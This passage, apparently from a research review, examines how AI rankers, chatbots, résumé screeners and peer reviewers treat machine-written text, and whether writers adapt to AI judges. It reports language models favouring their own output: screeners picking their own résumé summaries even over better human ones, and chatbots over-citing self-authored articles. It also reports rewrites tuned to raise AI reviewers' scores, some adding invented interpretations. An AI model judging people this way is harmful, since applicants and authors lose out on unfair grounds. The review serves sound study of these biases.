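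BM25 is the best check because it ranks by keywords and has no model of fluent prose. Its exposure shares were nearly as high as GPT-5-nano's. In Yu and colleagues' results, BM25 was slightly ahead in the last round, at 81.0% against 80.0%, although they write that the language-model ranker's exposure stayed consistently above BM25's. Only GPT-5-nano's lead in the middle, 76% against 68%, is large enough that it could reflect a substantial preference specific to language models, and a better grasp of relevance could explain that lead too.

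The experiment also removed an advantage of the real pages. A search engine can weigh a site's reputation and the links that point to it, but the two rankers used only the text. They therefore ranked a page from a well-known hospital on the same terms as a synthetic page with no history.

In a second scenario, the synthetic pages ranked poorly. GPT-5-nano wrote them without seeing the real pages, and a rewriting step then replaced names and numbers with plausible but wrong ones. Only 38% of these pages were correct. When they made up 67% of the pool, they took 19% of the places under BM25, a multiplier of 0.12, and fewer than one place in a thousand under the language-model ranker. They received at most 0.5% of citations. Machine authorship alone was therefore not enough for a high rank with either ranker. Comparing the two scenarios does not isolate the effect of false facts, because their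 synthetic pages also differed in how the model produced them.

Answer accuracy in the first scenario stayed between 68% and 71%, close to the 68% that both rankers achieved before any synthetic pages entered the pool. Yu and colleagues call this state "deceptively healthy" because the answers remain good while the evidence behind them shifts to machine-written pages. They also describe a collapse in source diversity, though they measured the machine-written share, not how much the pages differed from one another. Still, the synthetic pages could add little independent evidence because each one recombined the same ten originals, so eight agreeing pages in the results might all depend on a single original.

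### Feeding answers back into the index

Two years earlier, Chen and colleagues had built a simulation in which each round's output did become input for the next. They used 200 questions from each of four question-answering datasets and began with a large collection of human-written text. In the first round, five language models, including GPT-3.5, answered every question without a search tool, and the researchers added the answers to the collection. In each later round, a retriever found five texts for every question, the models answered from those texts, and the researchers added the new answers. Before adding any answer, they removed phrases that showed a model had written it, such as "As an AI language model".

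The simulation ran for ten rounds with ten retrieval set-ups and did not retrain or otherwise change them, so any growth in exposure came from changes in the collection.

When there were only five machine-written texts per question, the neural retriever BGE-base already gave them 81% to 86% of the top five places, depending on the dataset, and BM25 gave them 20% to 58%. By the tenth round, human-written texts held less than 10% of the top 50 places on all four datasets, averaged across the retrieval methods.

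A selection multiplier for this simulation would be misleading. It would be enormous because machine-written texts made up a tiny share of the collection, but almost all of the human texts were unrelated to the query. A useful pool contains only texts that could plausibly answer the query.

The growing supply of machine-written text also explains part of the decline in human text. Each round added five answers per question, so by the tenth round there were about 50, enough to fill the top 50. All of them directly addressed the question, whereas many human texts in the lower half of such a list would have been only marginally relevant. Supply explains less of the decline in the top five, where a few good human texts could have kept their places. In another run with BM25 and successively stronger models, the human share of the top five fell from 78% to 6% on one dataset and from 87% to 19%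 on another.

#### Why retrieval got worse while the answers did not

Chen and colleagues measured retrieval accuracy as the share of questions for which at least one of the top five texts contained the correct answer. The first batch of machine-written texts usually raised retrieval accuracy, but from the first round to the last it fell by an average of 21.4% on the NQ dataset and 19.4% on PopQA. The quality of the models' answers stayed about the same.

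Retrieval accuracy dropped on questions the models were already getting wrong, so their score hardly moved. When the models knew the answer, their texts repeated it, and the top five results filled with correct texts. When they were wrong, their texts repeated the error and pushed human texts with the right answer down the rankings. In the last rounds, fewer than 1% of questions changed between right and wrong from one round to the next.

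A person reading the search results would be worse off than the steady score suggests. On questions the models got wrong, the correct human text was still in the collection but ranked lower and lower. The results also became more repetitive. In the run with successively stronger models, a measure of shared three-word phrases among the top five texts rose from 27.5 to 78.2 on NQ.

False content fared better here than in the experiment by Yu and colleagues. When Chen and colleagues had the models write the first batch in support of chosen wrong answers, three neural retrievers still gave these texts between 49% and 74% of the top five places. The difference may come from the rankers. These retrievers score how well a text matches a question, and a confident wrong answer can match closely. A language model that reads the whole page is more likely to detect the error.

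The simulation leaves out most of what could slow the process on the real web. Every answer was published, nobody wrote anything new by hand, and the retrievers had no information about who published each text. Short factual questions also suit this kind of loop, because a machine-written text can be little more than the answer. The result is best read as showing what fixed retrievers would do if machine-written answers were the only new text.

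### When a chatbot retrieves its own answers

Simulations by Druck and Smith, in which a model receives articles based on its own earlier answers, help separate source bias from self-preference. The researchers used GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting from pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited. They counted a comparison question, such as one about the best restaurants in a city, as collapsed when all ten answers in a round named exactly the same items.

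In one version, a self-authored article replaced one original page per round. The first replacement raised the share of comparison questions that had collapsed from 3% to 23%. Replacing every page at once raised it to 29%, so a single article was enough to cause most of the increase. In a more realistic version, new articles joined the originals in a pool and competed with them for retrieval. Even then, 77% of the comparison questions had collapsed by the end.

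Druck and Smith then looked at which pages the model cited when all of them were available to it. It cited 39% of the self-authored articles, 9.4% of the original pages that a detector classed as AI-generated, and 7.4% of the human-written originals. The citation rate for self-authored articles was 5.3 times the rate for human-written pages, while the rate for other AI-generated pages was 1.3 times as high.

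GPT-5.2 did rate the self-authored articles higher on quality. But even among pages with top marks for relevance, organisation and directness, the model cited 38% of the self-authored articles and 13% of the originals. A regression that controlled for eight quality scores attributed 26 percentage points of the citation rate to self-authorship and essentially nothing to AI generation in general. Publishers would gain little from this preference by having a chatbot write up what they already know, but they might gain a lot by asking the chatbot for its answer and publishing that.

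Druck and Smith could not tell whether the model was responding to its own style or to its own answer. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, the answering model had also written the synthetic pages, but the citation multiplier was only 1.1 to 1.7. Those pages merged other people's material instead of expanding the model's own answer, so the smaller multiplier suggests that content matters more than style. The models and tasks differ too much for this comparison to settle the question.

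Nobody knows how often such articles turn up in real searches. A detector can estimate whether a page is AI-generated, but not whether it repeats what a particular chatbot would have answered. Someone who asks ChatGPT for the best films and then writes the article themselves would produce much the same effect, but a detector wouldn't flag the article.

### What live search results contain

Results from live search are less dramatic. Graphite, a marketing agency, collected the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 keywords in June 2025 and ran a detector on the English-language articles among them. The detector classed 14% of all these articles as machine-written, but only 7% of the first-place articles. For keywords that had both kinds of article, Graphite compared one of each, picked at random, and found that the human-written one tended to rank higher.

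Comparing first place with the full list avoids the need to estimate what is on the web, because the list itself serves as the pool. With 14% as the pool share and 7% as the exposure share, the multiplier is 0.46. The true figure is probably lower because of detector errors. In a separate test, the detector wrongly flagged 4.2% of human articles and missed 0.6% of machine-written ones. If the same error rates applied here, the true shares would be about 10% for the full list and 3% at first place, and the multiplier would be about 0.26.

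Calculating a multiplier for Google as a whole requires an outside estimate of the machine-written share of the pages it draws from. Graphite estimates in *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* that about half of newly published articles are machine-written, but search results also include years of older articles. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) measured the share across existing pages, using more than 5 million from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and correcting for their detectors' errors. About 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and the share had been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025.

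Counting back at that rate gives a pool share of 14% or 15% in June 2025, when Graphite collected its results. Graphite's 14% is about the same, so the multiplier is about 1 and machine-written text was neither favoured nor penalised overall. The comparison is rough because Visokay and colleagues include every language and type of page. They found more AI text on English pages, so the right pool share for English articles is probably higher and the multiplier lower.

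For Microsoft's search engine Bing, the multiplier depends heavily on the choice of pool. *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (He, Govindan and Madhyastha, 2025) classified whole sites and found that 10.0% of those in Bing's results for how-to searches were mostly machine-written, compared with 4.3% in a random sample from Common Crawl, which gives a multiplier of 2.5. But the random sample went back to 2020. Among sampled sites first captured after ChatGPT's launch, the share was 7.3%, which lowers the multiplier to 1.4. Among those first captured in 2024 or 2025, it was 10.1%, which gives a multiplier of 1. Bing also shows older sites, so that last pool contains too much machine-written text, and the best estimate lies somewhere between 1 and 2.5. Unlike Graphite, He and colleagues found no significant sign that machine-written sites ranked lower within the results.

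Later figures from the same project reverse the comparison. *DeGenTWeb* (He, Ardi and colleagues, 2026) reports that mostly machine-written sites made up 13.6% of sites in Bing results and 20.9% in Common Crawl, a multiplier of 0.6. The search results date from February to August 2025 and the crawl from January to July 2026. Because the share on the web was growing throughout, part of the apparent penalty in search comes from comparing older results with a newer crawl. About two-thirds of the searches returned at least one mostly machine-written site in the top 20. That finding does not depend on the crawl, and it may matter more to someone looking for instructions.

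### What chatbots cite

The citation share varies widely with the chatbot and the question. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four chatbots through their ordinary web interfaces. Of the 19,154 cited sources whose text they could retrieve, a detector classed about 16% as AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Microsoft's Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. These four figures are somewhat low compared with the overall share because they are percentages of all the sources a chatbot cited, including those the researchers could not read.

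Allaham and Diakopoulos treat their result as a lower bound. Their detector flagged none of 200 human texts written before ChatGPT, but it missed 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated news. If it missed the same proportion of AI-generated cited sources, the true share would be about 23%.

ChatGPT's 7.3% is far below the roughly 40% that Druck and Smith found in 2026. Both teams tested ChatGPT with web search, so differences in their questions and methods must account for much of the gap. Druck and Smith asked mostly for comparisons of products, businesses and places, where companies have good reason to publish generated articles in bulk. On their other questions, such as how to improve one's personal branding, the share was 20.6% in January. Questions about health and politics lead more often to official sources. In Allaham and Diakopoulos's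 study, government sites received a third of the citations to the 25 most-cited domains. The two teams also used different detectors, and Druck and Smith counted pages of mixed authorship as AI-generated.

For the same reasons, the rise from Graphite's 18% in 2025 to about 40% in 2026 does not establish a trend. Graphite's earlier study used a different detector, covered a broader mix of topics and included only articles and lists. The increase of 3.8 percentage points between January and June 2026 is better evidence of growth, because Druck and Smith used the same questions both times. That increase could reflect a growing pool as easily as a stronger preference, since the pool grew by roughly as much in those five months.

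### Can low live shares fit the simulations?

The two findings could be reconciled if few machine-written pages compete for the searches people make, but this explanation doesn't fit the order in which Google ranked the pages. Yu and colleagues gave each question up to 20 synthetic pages written specifically for it, whereas many machine-written pages on the live web may cover topics that hardly anyone looks up. Graphite's 14% would be compatible with a multiplier of 2 if only 7.5% of the eligible pages were machine-written. However, if Google favoured machine-written pages, they should be more common in first place than further down, and Graphite found them half as common there.

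Site reputation explains both the low share and the order. Visokay and colleagues sorted web domains into six tiers by how many well-linked domains linked to them. In August 2026, AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the most central tier, which includes Wikimedia and Harvard, and on 27.5% in the least central, which includes small-business and personal sites. The gap remained after they adjusted for language, page length and type of domain. The Pew Research Center found signs of AI authorship on around 10% of .com pages in 2026 but only about 1% of .edu and .gov pages.

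A search engine that relies on links will therefore show less machine-written text even if it ignores the prose. If it drew all its results from the most central tier, the pool share of 24% would become an exposure share of 11.6%, a multiplier of 0.42. If it then ranked those pages using a neural model with a multiplier of 1.6, like ANCE in the ranking test, the combined multiplier would be about 0.7. Machine-written text would look penalised overall, but a writer on an established site could still gain by having a chatbot rewrite a page.

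Chatbots seem to apply a similar filter to what they cite. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that the pages chatbots cite come from higher-ranked domains than their search results as a whole. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) reports that the domains cited in Google's AI-written summaries are more credible than those in the ordinary results on the same page. Nearly 30% of the cited domains do not appear in those results, so the exposure share in Google's ordinary results is a poor guide to the citation share in its summaries.

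The live data contradict the simulations if the simulations are read as forecasts of what Google shows. Machine-written articles had not taken over its results by June 2025, and they were less common near the top. The data don't rule out a preference for machine prose among otherwise similar pages, because none of these audits compared such pages. Researchers could test for this preference by comparing how machine-written and human-written pages rank for the same searches when they are on the same site and have similar ages and links. A search company could run a more controlled test by replacing a page's text with a machine-rewritten version and leaving everything else unchanged.

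## Checking two gatekeepers: résumé screening and peer review

A web page's rank depends on its site, age and links as well as its prose, so a preference for machine-written text is hard to isolate in live search. Résumé screening and peer review are easier to study because researchers can give a selector two versions of the same résumé or paper. Both also end in a decision that matters to the writer, such as whether to offer an interview or accept a paper. An applicant may polish a résumé with the same chatbot the employer uses to screen it, and an author may revise a paper with the same one a reviewer consults. ICML, a large machine-learning conference, arranged AI feedback for authors on about 4,500 papers before its 2026 deadline, though reviewers never saw that feedback.

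### Pairing human and machine résumés

Xu and colleagues ran a version of the paired-choice test on résumés. They started with 2,245 résumés from 24 occupations, which job seekers had written before chatbots were in common use. The résumés included free-text summaries of the applicants' skills and goals. Each of nine language models read every résumé without its summary and wrote a new summary of 30 to 80 words. The model then acted as the screener. It saw only its own summary and the applicant's, in random order, and picked the stronger candidate.

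Both summaries describe the same person, but one may do it better. Xu and colleagues controlled for this in two ways. They used a regression to adjust for measurable features of the text, including length, word complexity, tone, grammar and overlap with the rest of the résumé. They also had 18 online annotators judge pairs without knowing who had written them. Three annotators worked on each comparison between two kinds of writer, and each annotator judged 30 pairs.

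The study reports bias as how often the model picks its own summary minus how often it picks the applicant's. A bias of 82% therefore means the model picks its own summary in 91 of 100 pairs and the applicant's in 9, a selection multiplier of about 10. The table gives the bias after the regression adjustment. The last two columns come from a second test, in which the models revised the applicant's summary instead of writing a new one. The multipliers and the biases for revised summaries follow from the published regression coefficients.

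| Model | Bias, new summary | Multiplier | Bias, revised summary | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 10.0 | 49% | 2.9 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 79% | 8.5 | 69% | 5.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 78% | 8.1 | 47% | 2.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 6.0 | 64% | 4.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68% | 5.2 | 54% | 3.3 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 67% | 5.0 | 63% | 4.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 28% | 1.8 | 26% | 1.7 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 12% | 1.3 | 3% | 1.1 |
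| LLaMA-3.2-1B | −1% | 1.0 | −6% | 0.9 |

An abstract that Xu and colleagues published in October 2025 gives a range of 68% to 92%, and the revised study gives a range of 67% to 82% for the larger models.

The revision test is fairer than the main test, in which the model read the whole résumé before writing and could add facts to the summary that the applicant had put elsewhere. One applicant's own summary mentions a wish to work in customer service, an outgoing attitude and a knack for solving network problems. GPT-4o's version lists a degree, two languages and past work as a teacher, nursing aide, receptionist and cook. A screener that sees only the summaries has good reason to prefer GPT-4o's. In the revision test, the prompt required the models to keep every claim and add none. GPT-4o's multiplier then fell from 10 to 2.9, although LLaMA-3.3-70B's fell much less. Some of the fall may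 be because revised summaries also keep more of the applicant's wording.

The annotators' judgments support the finding that quality doesn't fully explain the models' preference for their own summaries. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3.3-70B consistently chose their own even where the annotators had judged the applicant's version better. But the annotators were online workers, and the recruiters an AI screener replaces may judge summaries differently.

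Much of the bias that Xu and colleagues call self-preference looks like source bias. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries over GPT-4o's, but the adjusted bias was only 12%, compared with 72% against human summaries. With the annotators' judgments as the measure of quality, none of the three models showed a statistically significant preference for its own text over another model's. An applicant would therefore gain much more from using any strong model than from guessing which one the employer uses. The study didn't test this directly, because no screener compared a human summary with another model's.

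### From paired choices to a shortlist

To estimate how the bias affects applicants, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlisting 30 times in each of the 24 occupations. For each run, they drew five candidates and entered each one twice, once with the human-written summary and once with a summary written by the screening model. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 or LLaMA-3.3-70B then picked four of the ten résumés for interview. A neutral screener would pick two of each kind on average.

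Averaged over the three models, candidates with machine-written summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation. The gap was widest in business occupations such as sales and accounting, and narrowest in fields such as agriculture and automotive work. It is unclear how many interview places these percentages represent. If 60% is a relative increase, candidates with machine-written summaries got about 2.5 of the four places and were 1.6 times as likely to be shortlisted as the others. If it is a difference between selection rates, which is how the study defines bias in the paired tests, they got 3.5 places and were seven times as likely.

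The simulation leaves out most of the differences between real applicants. Each candidate competed against another version of themselves with the same career, so writing style could decide choices that would normally depend on experience. The screener saw no job description or work history. Exactly half of the applicants used the screener's own model. In a real pool, the advantage of using that model would shrink as more applicants used it, and the remaining human writers would fall further behind. No recruiter looked at the shortlist, and nobody was interviewed or hired.

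Xu and colleagues suggest that repeated hiring rounds could lock in the style of the dominant models. Their simulation doesn't test this, because every run starts from the same human résumés. Some benefits of AI writing help also don't depend on a biased screener. Xu and colleagues cite work by Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton in which algorithmic writing help improved job seekers' résumés and increased hiring.

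#### What the remedies achieved

Xu and colleagues tried two remedies, both based on the idea that a model favours text it recognises as its own. One told the model to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the résumé and to judge only the content. This reduced LLaMA-3.3-70B's bias from 79% to 30%, but GPT-4o's only from 82% to 61% and DeepSeek-V3's only from 72% to 60%. GPT-4o's multiplier was still about 4.

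The other remedy was to have the original screener vote alongside two small models, LLaMA-3.2-1B and LLaMA-3.2-3B, which have little or no preference. This reduced the bias to 30% for GPT-4o, 23% for LLaMA-3.3-70B and 29% for DeepSeek-V3.

The vote's reduction in bias is less impressive than it looks, because replacing the two small models with coin flips would achieve much of it. Half the time, the coins would agree and outvote the large model, favouring each summary equally often. This would halve GPT-4o's bias, from 82% to 41%. The small models reduced the bias further, but if they are poor judges of candidates, they also make the employer's decisions worse. Xu and colleagues report how much bias remained but not how often the panel still picked the better candidate.

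### What machine-generated reviews reward

Research on AI in peer review relies heavily on ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference that makes its papers and reviews public, even for rejected papers. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) analysed reviews for ICLR 2026. A detector had classed 21% of the reviews as machine-generated. They selected about 9,000 papers that had received one fully human review and one fully machine-generated review. Because both kinds of review covered the same papers, differences in paper quality can't explain differences in the scores.

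Their abstract says that scores in the machine-generated reviews were a full point higher, but the averages in their results are 4.43 and 4.13, a gap of 0.3. Earlier data support the smaller figure. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) compared human and AI-assisted reviews of the same papers at ICLR 2024 and 2025. Scores in the AI-assisted reviews were 0.24 points higher for human-written papers and 0.34 points higher for AI-assisted ones.

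The human and machine-generated reviews also emphasized different topics. Human reviewers were 32% more likely to name clarity as a strength and 58% more likely to name it as a weakness. They also commented more often on the relevance of the research. Machine-generated reviews were 136% more likely to mention reproducibility and 84% more likely to mention scalability. GPT-4o sorted the comments into these categories, so the comparison depends on one language model's interpretation of text it didn't write.

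These results show that the criteria changed, but they don't show a preference for machine-written papers, because Abdulhai and colleagues didn't separate the papers by who had written them. The shift could even work against such papers. If a chatbot's contribution is fluent prose, a reviewer that gives clarity less weight should reward it less, although fluency can also affect a review without being mentioned in it. The shift affects the loop more directly by giving authors who want to score well with a machine reviewer a reason to write more about reproducibility and scalability, whether or not they use a model to do it.

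The criteria may also depend on the model and the prompt. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared reviews by three newer models with human reviews of 300 ICLR 2026 submissions. The models more often criticised missing baseline comparisons, while people more often raised computing costs. Gemini's reviews were the most generous. The OpenAI model and Claude were closer to the human scores for rejected papers and those accepted as posters, but gave lower scores to papers chosen for talks.

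### Do AI reviewers prefer machine-written papers?

Testing for a preference requires both human-written and AI-written papers. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVal*, took 100 human-written ICLR submissions on ten topics and had DeepSeek models write new papers from the same keywords. A DeepSeek model then played three reviewers, the authors replying to them, and the area chair, who sums up the reviews. It accepted any paper with an average score of at least 6.

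The AI reviewer accepted 78% of the machine-written papers and 49% of the human ones, a multiplier of about 1.6. The average scores were much closer, at 6.21 and 5.94. Because many papers scored near the threshold, a difference of less than 0.3 points in average score produced a difference of 29 percentage points in acceptance rate. The pattern also held when GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 did the reviewing, so self-preference alone can't explain it.

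These papers differed in more than their prose, however. Running real experiments would have taken too long, so the writing model predicted the results instead. Invented results can be tidier than the real ones human authors have to report. A reviewer that scores such a paper higher may be responding to its clean results without recognizing that they are invented.

Li and colleagues also asked people to compare 15 of the pairs. The judges preferred the human paper in 56.7% of comparisons and the machine-written one in 33.3%. But these were the pairs in which the AI reviewer had favoured the machine-written paper most strongly, so the result is weak evidence of how people would judge the other 85.

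#### Rewriting the same paper

A cleaner test keeps the research the same and changes only the writing. Li and colleagues had a model polish human-written papers paragraph by paragraph while preserving the content. With 40% of the text polished, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. The increase roughly equals the original gap between human and machine-written papers, though the average was still just below the threshold of 6.

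*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect with newer models. The researchers gave each of 60 ICLR 2026 papers to GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.4, together with an AI review of it, and asked for a rewrite. AI reviewers then scored both versions. Across 24 combinations of prompt, rewriter and reviewer, the rewritten papers gained an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. Each rewrite cost about 25 cents. Reviewers based on GPT models tended to raise their scores more than Claude did, which suggests some self-preference in addition to a general preference for the rewrites.

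The rewriting model saw the review and could respond to specific complaints, so some of the 0.45 points may come from those responses rather than from machine-sounding prose. Baumann and colleagues argue that the changes were mostly cosmetic. The rewrites used more hedging words, such as "may" and "suggests", and more emphatic words, such as "robust". The more substantial edits were mostly invented interpretations that the experiments didn't support. But Baumann and colleagues drew their conclusion from the edits alone and didn't ask human reviewers to score both versions for comparison.

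Some of the gains from AI feedback may reflect real improvements to the papers. Li and colleagues took rejected papers and had them revised in response to AI reviews. Scores rose by 0.36 points for human-written papers and 0.30 for machine-written ones. People who checked the revised machine-written papers found improvements on 81 of the 174 problems that editing could fix.

Rewriting also made the papers more alike. In Baumann and colleagues' test, the average similarity between abstracts and introductions of different papers rose from 0.497 to 0.529, on a scale where 1 means identical. This is direct evidence that a rewrite an AI reviewer rates more highly can reduce variety, at least as text-comparison software measures it.

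A preference for certain subjects could also affect variety. In Li and colleagues' simulation, human papers tended to score lower when their abstracts had more negative words. These papers often dealt with bias, risk or the limits of a method. After five rounds of revision, 5% of the human papers still hadn't been accepted, while every machine-written paper had passed by the third round of review. One of the human papers that kept failing had been accepted at ICLR 2024.

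#### What happens in real reviews

The preference is much harder to find outside the laboratory. Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference. They classed a text as AI-assisted if its vocabulary suggested that a model had produced more than 15% of it. At ICLR, reviewers who used AI scored human-written papers 0.25 points higher than other reviewers did, and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. The difference of 0.38 points looks like extra leniency towards AI-assisted papers.

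When Sharma and colleagues compared AI-assisted and human reviews of the same paper, most of the extra leniency disappeared. The remaining 0.10 points are only weak evidence of any effect. AI-assisted reviews were more lenient towards weak papers in general, and weak papers were more often AI-assisted. AI-assisted papers made up 6.2% of the papers that a separate human reviewer had rated lowest and 2.2% of those rated highest.

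The same pattern was more extreme when GPT-4o wrote whole reviews on its own, giving nearly every paper a score between 6 and 7. Suppose a model gives every paper 6.5. A paper that people rate at 3 gains 3.5 points, and one they rate at 6 gains 0.5. If AI-assisted papers are more common among those rated at 3, the model will seem to favour them even though it gives every paper the same score. GPT-4o did seem to favour AI-assisted papers across all ICLR 2025 submissions, by 0.63 points, but not among accepted papers at any of the three conferences.

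This doesn't rule out a small preference. After the papers were sorted by quality, each group contained only 29 to 173 AI-assisted papers, too few to detect a modest effect. The rewriting tests are also better suited to finding a preference for style, because they compare a paper with a rewritten version of itself.

Leniency towards weak papers can still help machine-written text get accepted. Human reviewers rated AI-assisted papers 0.97 points below human-written ones on average, while reviewers who used AI rated them 0.59 points below. Reviewers' use of AI therefore reduced the disadvantage for these papers but didn't turn it into an advantage. It probably moved the selection multiplier closer to 1, but not above it.

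### How far AI decides today

The conferences mostly give AI an advisory role. Abdulhai and colleagues write that ICLR prohibited machine-generated reviews, but the organisers' rules were looser. ICLR (2025) required authors and reviewers to disclose any use of a language model and held them responsible for its output. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* also requires reviewers who use a model to submit the original assessment they wrote themselves, which would let organisers see how much the model changed it.

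ICML had two sets of rules for using language models in peer review in 2026. One banned them entirely. The other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish a review, but not to identify the paper's strengths and weaknesses. According to ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, the conference caught 506 reviewers breaking the rules they had agreed to and rejected 497 papers linked to those reviewers.

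Other organisers are testing AI reviews under controlled conditions. AAAI, a general AI conference, added a machine-generated review to the human ones in 2026, and its plan ruled out numerical scores and automated decisions. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that 53.9% of survey respondents found these reviews useful, but 49.4% agreed that the reviews had missed points a human reviewer would probably have caught. NeurIPS is randomly assigning participating reviewers to work without AI, with open-ended AI help or with structured AI help. The language conference EMNLP shows AI reviews only to authors, after they have replied to the human reviewers.

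How much reviewers rely on chatbots in private can't be determined from official rules. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports signs of AI use in more than half of the ICLR 2026 reviews, including the 21% that a detector classed as fully machine-generated. A reviewer may have formed an opinion first and used the chatbot only to write it up, or may have copied the chatbot's score. The AI scores in real reviews vary much more than GPT-4o's, which suggests that many reviewers do more than copy.

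The final decision belongs to the area chairs, who also use AI. Sharma and colleagues found signs of it in about 49% of the chairs' written decisions at ICLR 2025. For papers with similar scores, the odds of acceptance were about 1.24 times as high when the decision text was AI-assisted. But when GPT-4o decided on 230 papers by itself, it accepted 19.1%, while the chairs had accepted 46.5%. The chairs were evidently not just following the model's advice, or at least not GPT-4o's.

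Human reviews also seem to influence decisions more than AI reviews do. Baumann and colleagues looked at about 8,000 ICLR 2026 papers that had both. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper has the higher average human score about 82% of the time and the higher average AI score 71% of the time. AI may have more influence when it screens papers before review. Baumann and colleagues report that ICLR 2026 used language models for such screening, and that conferences rarely disclose this automation.

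The evidence for hiring is weaker. Xu and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by the résumé website ResumeBuilder. Its headline is a forecast that 7 in 10 companies will use AI in hiring in 2025, and "use AI" could mean drafting job advertisements, sorting applications for a recruiter or rejecting people automatically. The AI makes the final decision only when it rejects people automatically. It would be more useful to ask employers what share of applications no person reads.

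### How partial use dilutes the effect

Suppose 21% of a conference's reviews are machine-generated, as at ICLR 2026. Suppose also that a chatbot rewrite raises a paper's score by 0.45 points with each machine reviewer, as in Baumann and colleagues' test, and doesn't change human reviewers' scores. The rewrite would then raise a paper's average score by 0.45 × 0.21, or about 0.09 points, on average. If each paper gets four reviews and the machine-generated ones are spread at random, 39% of papers get none and gain nothing. A gain of 0.09 could still change the decision on a borderline paper, but it is small compared with the usual disagreement among reviewers.

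Hiring doesn't average opinions in this way if an AI screens résumés first, because the recruiter never sees the applicants it rejects. The effect is diluted across employers instead. Suppose that 100 employers each shortlist four people and that half of all applicants use a chatbot to write their résumés. An AI with a multiplier of 1.6 draws up the shortlist at 30 employers, and a recruiter with no preference does so at the other 70. Machine-written résumés then take about 74 of the 120 places filled by AI and 140 of the other 280. Their share of all 400 places is 53.5%, a multiplier of only 1.15. But someone who applies only to employers with AI screening faces the full 1.6 every time.

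## Finding out whether writers adapt to AI selectors

The second link in the loop depends on who writers believe is judging them and whether that belief changes what they write. An applicant who thinks a recruiter reads every application has no reason to write for a model, even if a model draws up the shortlist.

Writers can respond to an AI selector in three ways. They can have a model write the text, as an applicant does by pasting in a chatbot's cover letter. They can write the text themselves but imitate a model's style, for instance by using words it uses often. They can also optimise a page's structure for AI search by adding statistics, quotations or summaries that a chatbot can easily use in an answer. Having a model write the text raises the machine-written share of the pool. Imitation doesn't raise that share, but it makes human writing harder to tell from a model's. Optimisation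 usually raises the share too, because most published methods use a language model to do the rewriting.

### What would tie these responses to selection

People also do these things for reasons other than adapting to AI selectors, such as saving time. People who read a lot of chatbot text may pick up its words, much as they pick up expressions from colleagues. Publishers were adding headings and statistics for human readers and ordinary search engines long before chatbots began citing sources.

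The clearest test is to assign writers at random to an AI judge or a human one, give both groups the same tools, time and rewards, and compare their texts. If the writers with the AI judge use a chatbot more, convenience can't explain the difference, because the chatbot saves both groups the same effort. To detect imitation, researchers would also have to prevent both groups from using chatbots, so that any machine-like phrasing came from the writers themselves. Outside the laboratory, researchers could test for optimisation when a search company changes its criteria, by comparing publishers who depend on that company with similar publishers who don't.

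Most studies of optimisation change the text and record how the selector reacts. This measures what writers could gain by adapting, but not whether they adapt.

### Experiments that change the judge

*AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments on whether people behave differently when an AI judges them instead of a person. The 12 preregistered studies, most of them about applying for a job or a college place, had 13,342 participants in total. The researchers told some participants that an AI would assess them and others that a person would. They expected people to present themselves as more analytical to an AI, because many people assume that AI values logic over feeling.

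In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a fictitious college and rated how they would approach an unspecified task. On a seven-point scale, the average for an analytical approach was 6.00 with an AI assessor and 5.59 with a human one. The average for an intuitive approach was 4.20 with the AI and 4.82 with the human. Another study included people who faced no assessment. Their analytical average was 5.42, compared with 5.60 with a human assessor and 5.85 with an AI, so the AI raised the average by more than twice as much as the human did.

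A shift of this size could change who gets a job. Some participants in that study described themselves once to an AI and once to a person, at least four days apart. If an employer had required an average of 6 on the analytical scale, 27% of these participants would have qualified only with the AI assessor. Some of them might have qualified only once even with the same assessor both times, since people rarely answer the same questions identically twice.

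Goergen and colleagues then replaced the ratings with a ranking that decided whether participants could join a research pool. Participants ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. The ranks of the four analytical attributes add up to 10 if all four come first and to 26 if all four come last. Among 1,789 people, the median total was 16 when an algorithm assessed them and 18 when a person did, a difference equivalent to moving one analytical attribute up two places. In a later study, the median was 18 for participants who expected only an AI to assess them, 20 for those who expected only a person, and 19 for those who expected an AI to screen them and a person to make the final decision. Such mixed arrangements are common in hiring, so applicants there may adapt less than participants did in the main experiments.

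People seem to respond to their beliefs about what the AI rewards. When Goergen and colleagues asked participants to write down why an algorithm might also be able to judge emotion and intuition, the effect reversed, and these participants ranked the analytical attributes slightly lower than people with a human assessor did. This matters for the loop because popular beliefs about AI may be wrong. If applicants stress logic but the real selector rewards fluent prose, they have adapted without moving any closer to what it rewards.

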